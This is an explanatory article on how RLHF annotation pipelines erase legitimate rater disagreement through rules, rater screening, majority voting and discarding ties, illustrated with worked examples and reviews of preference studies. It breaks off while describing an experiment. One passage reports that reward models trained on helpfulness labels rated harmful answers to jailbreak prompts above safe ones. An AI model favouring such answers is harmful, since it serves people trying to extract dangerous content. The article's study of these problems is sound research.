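# How annotation pipelines remove legitimate disagreement from preference labels

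## How a preference label is made

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people who compare answers. A paid worker reads a request and two candidate responses, then says which response is better. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and train models on them, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is most useful for qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as tone or the right amount of detail. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

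Workers disagree about which response is better, often for good reasons. For example, one pictures a hurried reader and another a patient one, so they pick different responses. Training usually needs a single verdict per comparison, so this disagreement tends to be lost between the workers' votes and the finished data. Four common practices remove it: writing guidelines that settle unclear requests by rule, removing workers who depart from the consensus, taking a majority vote, and discarding ties and comparisons with low agreement.

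### From a request to a trained model

A preference pair is one request with two responses. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, judge each pair. Most accounts of what happens to their votes give little detail, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs that the chipmaker NVIDIA released for anyone to use.

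The NVIDIA team took requests that real users had typed to chatbots and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Two data vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The raters worked from written guidelines that listed tasks to skip (such as requests for medical advice or for knowledge of events after July 2024) and explained how to score each response for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness.

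Three to five raters then voted on each pair independently. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with −1 and +1 meaning "slightly better" and no zero. Raters who thought both responses worthless could mark them as invalid, and every rater had to justify the choice in a sentence or two. Scales differ between projects. Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without one.

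Next, software combined the votes on each pair into one aggregate label. It threw out any pair that one or more raters had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three votes that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs with a label of zero stayed in the published dataset, but the team left them out of the next step.

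That next step is the reward model, which gives any response a score. The team took an existing language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and added a small final layer that outputs one number instead of text. They then trained the whole model until preferred responses tended to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model receives the request and the response, but not the raters' written justifications or their assumptions about who was asking.

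Finally, developers use the reward model to train the chat model. The chat model writes several responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No rater takes part in this step, so whatever the reward model learned from the labels now applies to requests that no rater ever saw. The effect can be large. Using the reward model trained on its English-language labels, the NVIDIA team raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests from real users.

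The four practices act at different points along this path, all of them before the reward model exists.

| Step | What happens | Practice that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Two models answer the same request | |
| Guidelines | Raters read instructions on how to judge | Settling unclear requests by rule |
| Voting | Several raters judge the pair separately | Removing raters who depart from consensus |
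| Combination | Software computes one aggregate label | Majority voting, or averaging |
| Selection | Software drops some of the pairs | Discarding ties and low-agreement pairs |
| Reward model | Training fits scores to the remaining labels | |
| Chat model | Training favours high-scoring responses | |

The order of the steps in the middle rows can vary. NVIDIA's software dropped some pairs before averaging and set others aside afterwards, and a project can remove a rater before voting starts or after it ends.

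NVIDIA's procedure is not unusual. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that reward models currently learn to predict the majority label and that developers filter out or downweight items with high disagreement. In their view, this practice rests on a usually unstated assumption that combining raters' votes recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

### Five votes on a kettle

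Suppose a user asks, "How do I descale a kettle?" and a model gives two correct responses. Response A is a guide with headings and bullets that covers what you need, the steps, and some tips for hard water. Response B is two plain sentences telling the user to boil equal parts of white vinegar and water and leave it for half an hour, then rinse the kettle and boil it once with fresh water.

Five raters vote on the NVIDIA scale, where −3 means that A is much better and +3 that B is much better.

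| Rater | Whom the rater pictured | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone reading at a desk | −2 |
| 2 | Someone reading at a desk | −2 |
| 3 | Someone reading at a desk | −1 |
| 4 | Someone listening to a voice assistant | +2 |
| 5 | Someone listening to a voice assistant | +3 |

The request could come from someone reading the answer or someone hearing it through a loudspeaker. Headings and bullets help a reader find the right step, but they are a nuisance when read aloud. None of the five raters was careless. The table has a middle column only because the case is invented. An ordinary preference dataset records the vote but not the person the rater had in mind.

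### What a score gap means

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that links scores to choices. Write $r_A$ for the score of response A and $r_B$ for the score of response B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A leads by one point, 88 per cent if it leads by two, and 95 per cent if it leads by three. Each additional point multiplies the odds that the rater picks A by about 2.7.

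A score gap therefore predicts how reliably people will choose one response over the other. A tiny improvement that every rater notices would produce a large gap, so the gap does not measure how much better a response is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process and warns that it does not imply that human values really are single numbers. A gap near zero does not show why the raters are split. They may hardly care which response wins, or half of them may strongly want A while the other half strongly want B.

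Training fits the scores by minimising a penalty, which for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the winning response. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The penalty doesn't depend on how strongly a rater felt, and many projects reduce their votes to a winner and a loser before this step. The NVIDIA team instead multiplied the penalty by the strength of the aggregate label, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better".

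The formula can represent a divided public if the divided votes reach it. Suppose ten separate verdicts on a pair enter training and seven favour A. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.85, which predicts a 70 per cent preference for A. If the pipeline first reduces the ten verdicts to one label, "A wins", the other three verdicts are lost. Every increase in the gap then lowers the penalty a little more, even beyond 0.85, so the gap grows until other pairs or the end of training limit it. Much of the four practices' effect on disagreement comes from this mechanism. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons does not uncover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score also reflects the sampling scheme, the labels and the penalty that the developer chose.

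### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of how much raters agree is the share of their votes that match. This overstates their agreement, because two people who vote at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance matches. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when raters agree less than that.

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike. The quadratic-weighted version squares the distance between the two votes:

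$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance between the two raters' votes on the same pair}}{\text{average squared distance expected by chance}}$$

The chance figure comes from matching every vote of one rater with every vote of the other, regardless of which pair of responses each vote was about. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same voting scale, uses this version because it penalises −3 against +3 much more heavily than −1 against +1. The squared distance is 36 for the first disagreement and 4 for the second.

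An example with two raters and four preference pairs is enough to show the effect. Rater 1 votes the same way in both versions of the example, while rater 2 disagrees mildly in one and severely in the other.

| Preference pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2, mild | Rater 2, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Second | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Third | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Fourth | +3 | +3 | −3 |

Two of the four votes match in either version, so plain kappa is 0.33 both times. The squared distances tell the versions apart. They average 2 in the mild version and 18 in the severe one, against 10 by chance in both, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.8 for mild disagreement and −0.8 for severe. (Some software counts steps between the available options, which makes −1 and +1 neighbours on a scale without a zero. The figures shift, but the ranking does not.)

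In the mild version, the two raters named opposite winners in half of the pairs and still reached a weighted kappa of 0.8. NVIDIA's 2025 paper takes values above 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability. Raters can therefore disagree often about which response is better and still get a high weighted kappa, as long as their ratings differ only slightly.

Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of pairs. For a single pair, such as the one about the kettle, a pipeline measures the spread of the votes and counts the pair as low-agreement if the spread exceeds the pipeline's limit.

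### What laboratories disclose

NVIDIA's datasets matter so much here because the companies behind the most widely used chat models publish very little about their own labels. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information. Of these, 34 cover how a company builds its model, including what instructions it gives the people who produce its human-generated data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so a commercial developer can evidently meet the standard.

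The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which replaced many of its items and made some of them stricter. But other evidence also suggests a decline in transparency. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 after a significant delay.

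The index covers models that were current in May 2025. For 2026, the best guide is the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, in which Lambert still calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and reports that leading laboratories treat such data as a competitive advantage. Even the balance between verdicts from humans and from other AI models is unknown for the latest systems. OpenAI is a partial exception. It released its rater instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, and it publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its current models should behave, but it has not made public how that document translates into instructions for raters.

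Most documented cases of the four practices therefore come from open datasets and academic experiments. These can establish that a practice exists and how it affects a given set of votes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it. The same vendors serve both open research projects and commercial labs. The NVIDIA team notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, directly or through firms such as Scale AI. But vendor and customer agree on the instructions for each contract, so a vendor may follow different rules for different customers.

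## Legitimate disagreement, error and having no preference

The five kettle raters split because they pictured different people. Their disagreement was legitimate, meaning that each rater understood the task, read both responses carefully and would give the same verdict again. The same votes can have other causes. If response A had also told the user to add a splash of bleach, for example, some raters might have chosen it because they missed that instruction.

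| What went wrong | How it could happen with the kettle | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater always picks the response on the left | Swapping the two responses |
| Misunderstanding | The rater thinks −3 means that B is much better | Asking the rater to explain the vote |
| Missed factual error | The rater skims past the bleach | Pointing it out and asking again |
| No preference | The rater likes both equally, but the scale has no zero | Asking again a few days later |

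Errors are less clear-cut than the table suggests. One rater may overlook a wrong date in a long answer, while another notices it and still thinks the answer is better. Only the first has made a mistake, since the second gives accuracy less weight than some colleagues would.

The hardest condition to check is that the rater would give the same verdict again, because preference datasets rarely include two votes from the same rater on the same pair.

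### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restores the individual votes to two datasets whose published versions had only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. The raters chose a response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the paper derives preferences from the differences in score. It also includes the pairs with high disagreement that NVIDIA had left out of its public release.

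The study counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. About 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 met this definition. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.8 that NVIDIA takes as a sign of strong reliability.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why the raters might have split.

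| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
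| Complexity | How technical to make an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A false claim about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Four other categories cover safety and refusals and apply mostly to MultiPref. In 20 per cent of its coded pairs, for example, both responses were refusals and the raters disagreed about which was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' individual preferences, which makes it a mistake to treat it as random noise. (They also found that standard reward models score diverging pairs about as decisively as agreed ones.)

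The shares are rough estimates. Coders could list several causes for one pair, so the ten shares add up to about 160 per cent in each dataset. The team built its categories from 100 pairs per dataset, and in a sample of that size a share of 20 per cent could easily be 12 or 28 per cent in the full data. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical lists of causes as a match.

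The study also has two larger gaps. The team coded only pairs on which raters disagreed. Chatbot answers often differ in length anyway, so without a matching sample of agreed pairs it is hard to say whether length differences are unusually common where raters disagree. The researchers also inferred the causes themselves, without going back to the raters. A difference in length gives two people a possible reason to disagree, but it does not show that either of them would vote the same way a week later.

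### Votes with no preference behind them

Based on sixty years of behavioural research, Ghafouri and colleagues think that many raters have no stable preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that looked almost random. Later studies found that people build many preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" than when it is described as having "10% mortality". Raters may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

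Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task demands it. They would discard such responses or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot, so it shifts with whatever seems important at the time. They would improve the question and interpret the answers with caution.
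- A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or a confused rater. They would repair the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if the rater's view has not fully settled. They would train on these, with methods that allow for variety.

They tried the scheme on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people chatted with language models about topics of their own choosing and scored the answers on a slider. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers classed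 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not settled.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are from these numbers, because they looked only at inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on whether they could imagine anyone caring about the content. They could not for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Some of these inconsistencies may instead come from how the scores were collected. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that builds on the dataset, participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening prompt on a slider that hid the numbers. The same greeting might score 50 alongside good answers and 100 alongside bad ones.

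The other analysis uses harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a paraphrase of it. Large gaps were much rarer for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5 per cent of raters) than for the reactor pair (24 per cent).

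Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11 per cent. They gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median. Then they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, using 50 as the cut-off. The 17 flips came from comparing votes by the more consistent half with votes drawn from all raters. When only the less consistent half voted, 11 verdicts flipped. The paper's headline figure for removing inconsistent raters is 18.6 per cent, which appears to be the two counts added together.

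The inconsistency score compares how widely a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they vary across random sets of prompts, so it has little to do with whether raters change their minds. Li and colleagues chose prompts that run from benign to clearly harmful, with most in between. A rater who separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore be scored as inconsistent, while one who calls everything on the theme harmful is scored as consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The experiment shows that borderline harm verdicts depend on who votes, but it is weak evidence that the raters it removed had no real opinion.

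### Verdicts on length and layout

Neither analysis tested preferences about length or layout. The models in PRISM were told to keep answers under 50 words, and the PluriHarms raters judged requests without seeing answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than stating an abstract preference, and that many such choices are probably stable, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

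*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) provides a closer test. Participants compared two answers to questions they had really put to ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again and favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time. They did so for 74 per cent of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better", although with so few repeats that difference could be chance. About a third of their verdicts did not hold, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and had no user to imagine.

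This much instability could by itself produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose that all raters share an underlying preference on every pair, but each vote has a 20 per cent chance of going against it. A rater will then repeat a verdict 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and four such raters will not be unanimous on 59 per cent of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). MultiPref also has four raters per pair, and Zhang and colleagues found diverging votes on 39 per cent of pairs. The comparison is crude, because some of the changed verdicts may have been moves to "about the same" and the 39 per cent leaves out the mildest disagreements. Even so, the rate of disagreement alone doesn't show how much of it is legitimate.

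Judgements of layout may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were and later rescored some pairs in reverse order. They gave the same score for similarity of form in 18 of 24 cases, and the average change was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People seem to notice form reliably. They would need to do this to have stable preferences about form, but the result doesn't show that they have them.

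Raters' explanations, such as the sentence or two that NVIDIA requires from each rater, are weak evidence of a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between short chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and some wrote a justification for the answer they had turned down. However, no answer was longer than 500 characters, and participants could no longer see both when they explained their choice. They would probably notice if two plain sentences were replaced with a page of headings and bullets.

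### Changes in the rater's own state

A rater's preferences can also drift for reasons unrelated to the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful work may gradually change what raters reward. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift, and a rater state confound when it affects the recorded label. For example, after weeks of reading conversations about abuse or suicide, a rater might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort.

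Collecting more votes does not remove a shift in one direction. If a fraction $f$ of the votes come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing a response by $\delta$, then the response's expected share of the vote rises by $f\delta$. With a fifth of the votes affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may also shift together, in which case their votes provide less information than the same number of independent votes. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

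This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence of such a shift among preference raters. They say it would count against their hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for changes in topic, model and guidelines. They make no predictions about length or layout, though a tired rater might choose whichever answer is quicker to read.

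### Testing a verdict

To judge whether a disagreement is legitimate, a project team can check whether the rater repeats the verdict, whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes, and whether it changes when the rater learns who the user is.

To test whether raters repeat their choices, the project shows them some pairs again, preferably on another day and in reverse order. The delay keeps memory from producing a match, and also helps if the rater was tired or upset the first time. Reversing the order keeps a habit of picking the left-hand answer from producing one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items and estimate that this adds 5 to 10 per cent to the cost. But their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater will identify only the least consistent raters, because with 20 repeats, someone whose true rate is 68 per cent could easily score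 anywhere from 50 to nearly 90.

Rewording means asking the same question in other words, such as which answer "assists the user effectively" instead of which is "helpful". If the verdict changes with the wording, the preference is probably constructed. Describing the user means filling in what the request left out, such as that the kettle's owner is listening to a voice assistant. This needs care, because extra information can create a preference as well as reveal one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that when raters had to check answers for specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely.

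An error that the rater never notices will pass all these checks. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a remedy from another labelling task, in which people judge how two sentences relate in meaning. Raters gave a label and a reason, then read everyone's reasons, including their own, in a second round and said which were valid. If a rater no longer stood by any of their reasons for a label, the researchers counted that label as an error. Disagreement that remains after raters have read each other's reasons is much more likely to be legitimate.

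Some raters are still hard to classify. A rater who always prefers the shorter answer will give the same verdict when a pair is repeated or reworded, but so will one who picks the shorter answer without reading either. It is more informative to describe the user. If a student has asked for a full revision guide and the rater still picks a two-sentence answer, the rater is following a habit, which is a fault unless the project asked for personal taste. A few pairs in which the shorter answer is plainly wrong would help identify raters who are not reading. A rater who rejects those wrong answers and picks the long guide for the student probably has a considered view that most people want brevity, in which case disagreement with colleagues who favour more detail is legitimate.

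Another rater picks the kettle guide on Monday and the two plain sentences on Thursday. The rater may have no preference, or may have pictured someone reading on Monday and someone listening on Thursday. A pipeline that screens for consistency might remove the rater in either case. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by specifying the user and repeating the comparison several times for each. If the rater always picks the guide for the reader and the plain sentences for the listener, the rater has two stable preferences, and nothing in the original request showed which one to apply. If the rater's choices keep changing for the same user, the rater probably has no preference, and a tie would have been the accurate record.

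The most awkward case is a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "complete" and so favours the long guide for everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect this, because the rater applies the same reading every time. An interview might reveal it. The disagreement is legitimate if the guidelines do not define "helpful". If they define it differently, the rater has misunderstood them, and a clearer instruction should help.

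## The user a rater has to imagine

Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle knows why they are asking and how they will receive the answer, but the rater who later compares two answers has only the typed request to go on. When the better answer depends on something the request leaves out, the rater has to make an assumption about it before choosing, often without noticing.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked about 40 contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The team acknowledges in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that the raters were not the users, so a user's intention could differ from the one a rater inferred. OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because they had to speculate too much about how people would use it. For example,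 a toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but might help someone building a filter for toxic text.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many preference pairs, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgement. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

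The implicit user of a set of labels is the reader, purpose and setting for which those labels are right, though these are not recorded anywhere. It may differ from the user any particular rater pictured. A single label leaves the implicit user vague. In the kettle example, "A wins" could be right for a student or a plumber, as long as they are reading a screen. More labels narrow it down. If raters also prefer answers that explain every technical term, the labels suit a beginner with time to read. A dataset can have different implicit users for different kinds of request, even if nobody chose them.

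### Averaging over imagined users

Pitis and colleagues model a rater's verdict as two steps. The rater infers an intent from the prompt, then picks a response with that intent in mind. Call each combination of reader, purpose and setting a context. The chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_c w_c \, p_c$$

where $w_c$ is the chance that raters imagine context $c$ and $p_c$ is the chance that they prefer A when they do.

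In the kettle example, A is the guide with headings and bullets, and B is the two plain sentences. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters imagine someone reading at a desk and 40 per cent imagine someone using a voice assistant, with these invented preferences:

| Imagined user | Share of raters | Chance of preferring A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk reader | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Voice user | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
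| Everyone pooled | 1.00 | | 0.60 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, raters who imagine a desk reader favour A by a score gap of 2.2, and those who imagine a voice user favour B by 1.7. Pooling their labels gives a gap of about 0.4 in favour of A, which is a mild preference that neither group holds.

Suppose a company uses the labels to train a voice assistant. If its users share the tastes of the raters who imagined them, A suits only 15 per cent of them, although it won 60 per cent of the labels. The raters may have judged both contexts correctly. The error comes entirely from the weights, because desk readers have a weight of 0.6 in the labels but don't use the product.

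A single default answer is a compromise even when a product's users match the raters' guesses. If 60 per cent of users are reading and 40 per cent are listening, giving everyone A suits 60 per cent of all users, while giving A to readers and B to listeners would suit 88 per cent. If only one answer is possible, A is the better choice as long as at least 47 per cent of users are reading.

### The same answer, read and heard

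Two experiments have compared people who read chatbot answers with people who listened to them. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, took GPT-4's answers to 80 requests and had three raters judge each one as text or as speech, on scales from 0 to 2. Scores for helpfulness, relevance and correctness hardly changed. When people listened, the length score fell from 1.70 to 1.44, and the scores for amount of information and ease of understanding fell less. Nine in ten of the low length scores went to answers that were too long. Cho and colleagues point out that bullet lists and parentheses do not translate into speech.

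*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared which of two answers people preferred when reading and when listening. For 100 exchanges from the PRISM dataset, the researchers collected about nine ratings of each response from readers and another nine from listeners. The two groups favoured the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the mismatches were near-ties, and agreement was higher when only clearer winners were counted. But the effect of listening also differed from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain.

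Longer responses scored higher in both groups, though the effect was weaker among listeners. The 0.15 in the kettle example is therefore plausible for a guide full of headings and bullets, but it would be a poor guess for voice users in general. A rater at a screen who tries to imagine a listener has to make this kind of guess for every pair.

### What a reward model learns without the user

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when training data omit hidden context, their term for any information that affects raters' verdicts but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the user a rater imagined, the rater's identity and random error, so their result covers mistakes as well as legitimate disagreement.

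Standard training provably ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. For chatbot responses, it is the average chance that a rater prefers the response to another response to the same request, taken across all raters and the users they imagined.

The proof depends on what happens when Bradley-Terry training reaches its best fit. For each response $a$, the scores then satisfy

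$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for $a$ against every other response, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, so the responses that win more often on average must get higher scores. The win rates on the right are averaged over contexts, so they no longer show differences between contexts.

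With only two responses, the rule puts the more popular one first. Adding a third can produce a surprising ranking. Suppose response C is B plus one short sentence on how often to descale. Nearly everyone prefers C to B, and B and C do equally well against A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the guide | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| B, two sentences | 0.40 | – | 0.05 | 0.225 |
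| C, three sentences | 0.40 | 0.95 | – | 0.675 |

C comes first even though 60 per cent of raters prefer A to it. The best-fitting scores put C about 0.2 points above A, and so wrongly predict that 56 per cent of raters would choose C over A. C leads because it easily beats B, an almost identical answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that near-duplicates are common in this setting because a language model tends to produce many versions of a few answers. The ranking then depends partly on which versions the model happened to generate.

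A pipeline that takes a majority vote on each pair before training produces a different ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. Response A wins both of its contests, so it returns to first place.

For the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues make strong assumptions: unlimited votes, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a separate score for each response that training can set freely. Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption, in which case responses that turn up more often count for more in the average. Real projects are much further from these conditions. NVIDIA, for example, collected only one pair of responses for each request in its 2025 dataset. One neural network also has to score the responses to every request, so training can't set each score freely.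 Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model restricted in this way can even rank a response below one that every rater considers worse. The Borda result is a good guide to how training treats missing information, but it does not predict the scores of any particular reward model.

Votes also do not record how much is at stake for each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while richer students would slightly prefer other content. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one student in five gains 10 points from the information and the rest lose 1 each. Including it helps students by 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of the votes go against it.

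Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The kettle answers don't meet that condition, because reading aloud spoils a guide with headings but barely affects two plain sentences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many votes it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that needs only two responses and two types of user.

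Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, although the missing information there was the standard of judgement, not the user. Raters judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4 per cent, and one trained on both sets, with nothing to mark which was which, did so for 25 per cent.

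### Telling raters who is asking

If much of the disagreement arises because raters don't know who is asking, they should agree more once they are told. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, using requests from five chatbot evaluation datasets. They first had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests by type, allowing more than one type per request.

| Type of request | Example | Share |
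|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

Not every open-ended request is missing context that would change the verdict. The next step gives a better estimate of how many are, because three language models judged whether each request needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 requests, or 53 per cent, did.

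For those requests, the models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers as context. A request for help with a first pumpkin pie might lead to "Do you have any dietary restrictions or preferences?", with answers such as "None", "Vegan" and "Low-sugar". GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that together the answers described a consistent user. Requests had about nine questions on average. When 251 people checked a sample of 154 requests, they considered about 76 per cent of the questions important and 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic.

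The experiment had three settings. In the standard one, neither the chatbots nor the judges saw any context. In the second, only the judges saw the context. In the third, both did. Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of chatbots on 100 requests in each setting. Three people judged each comparison, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five language models also judged comparisons on all 1,881 requests.

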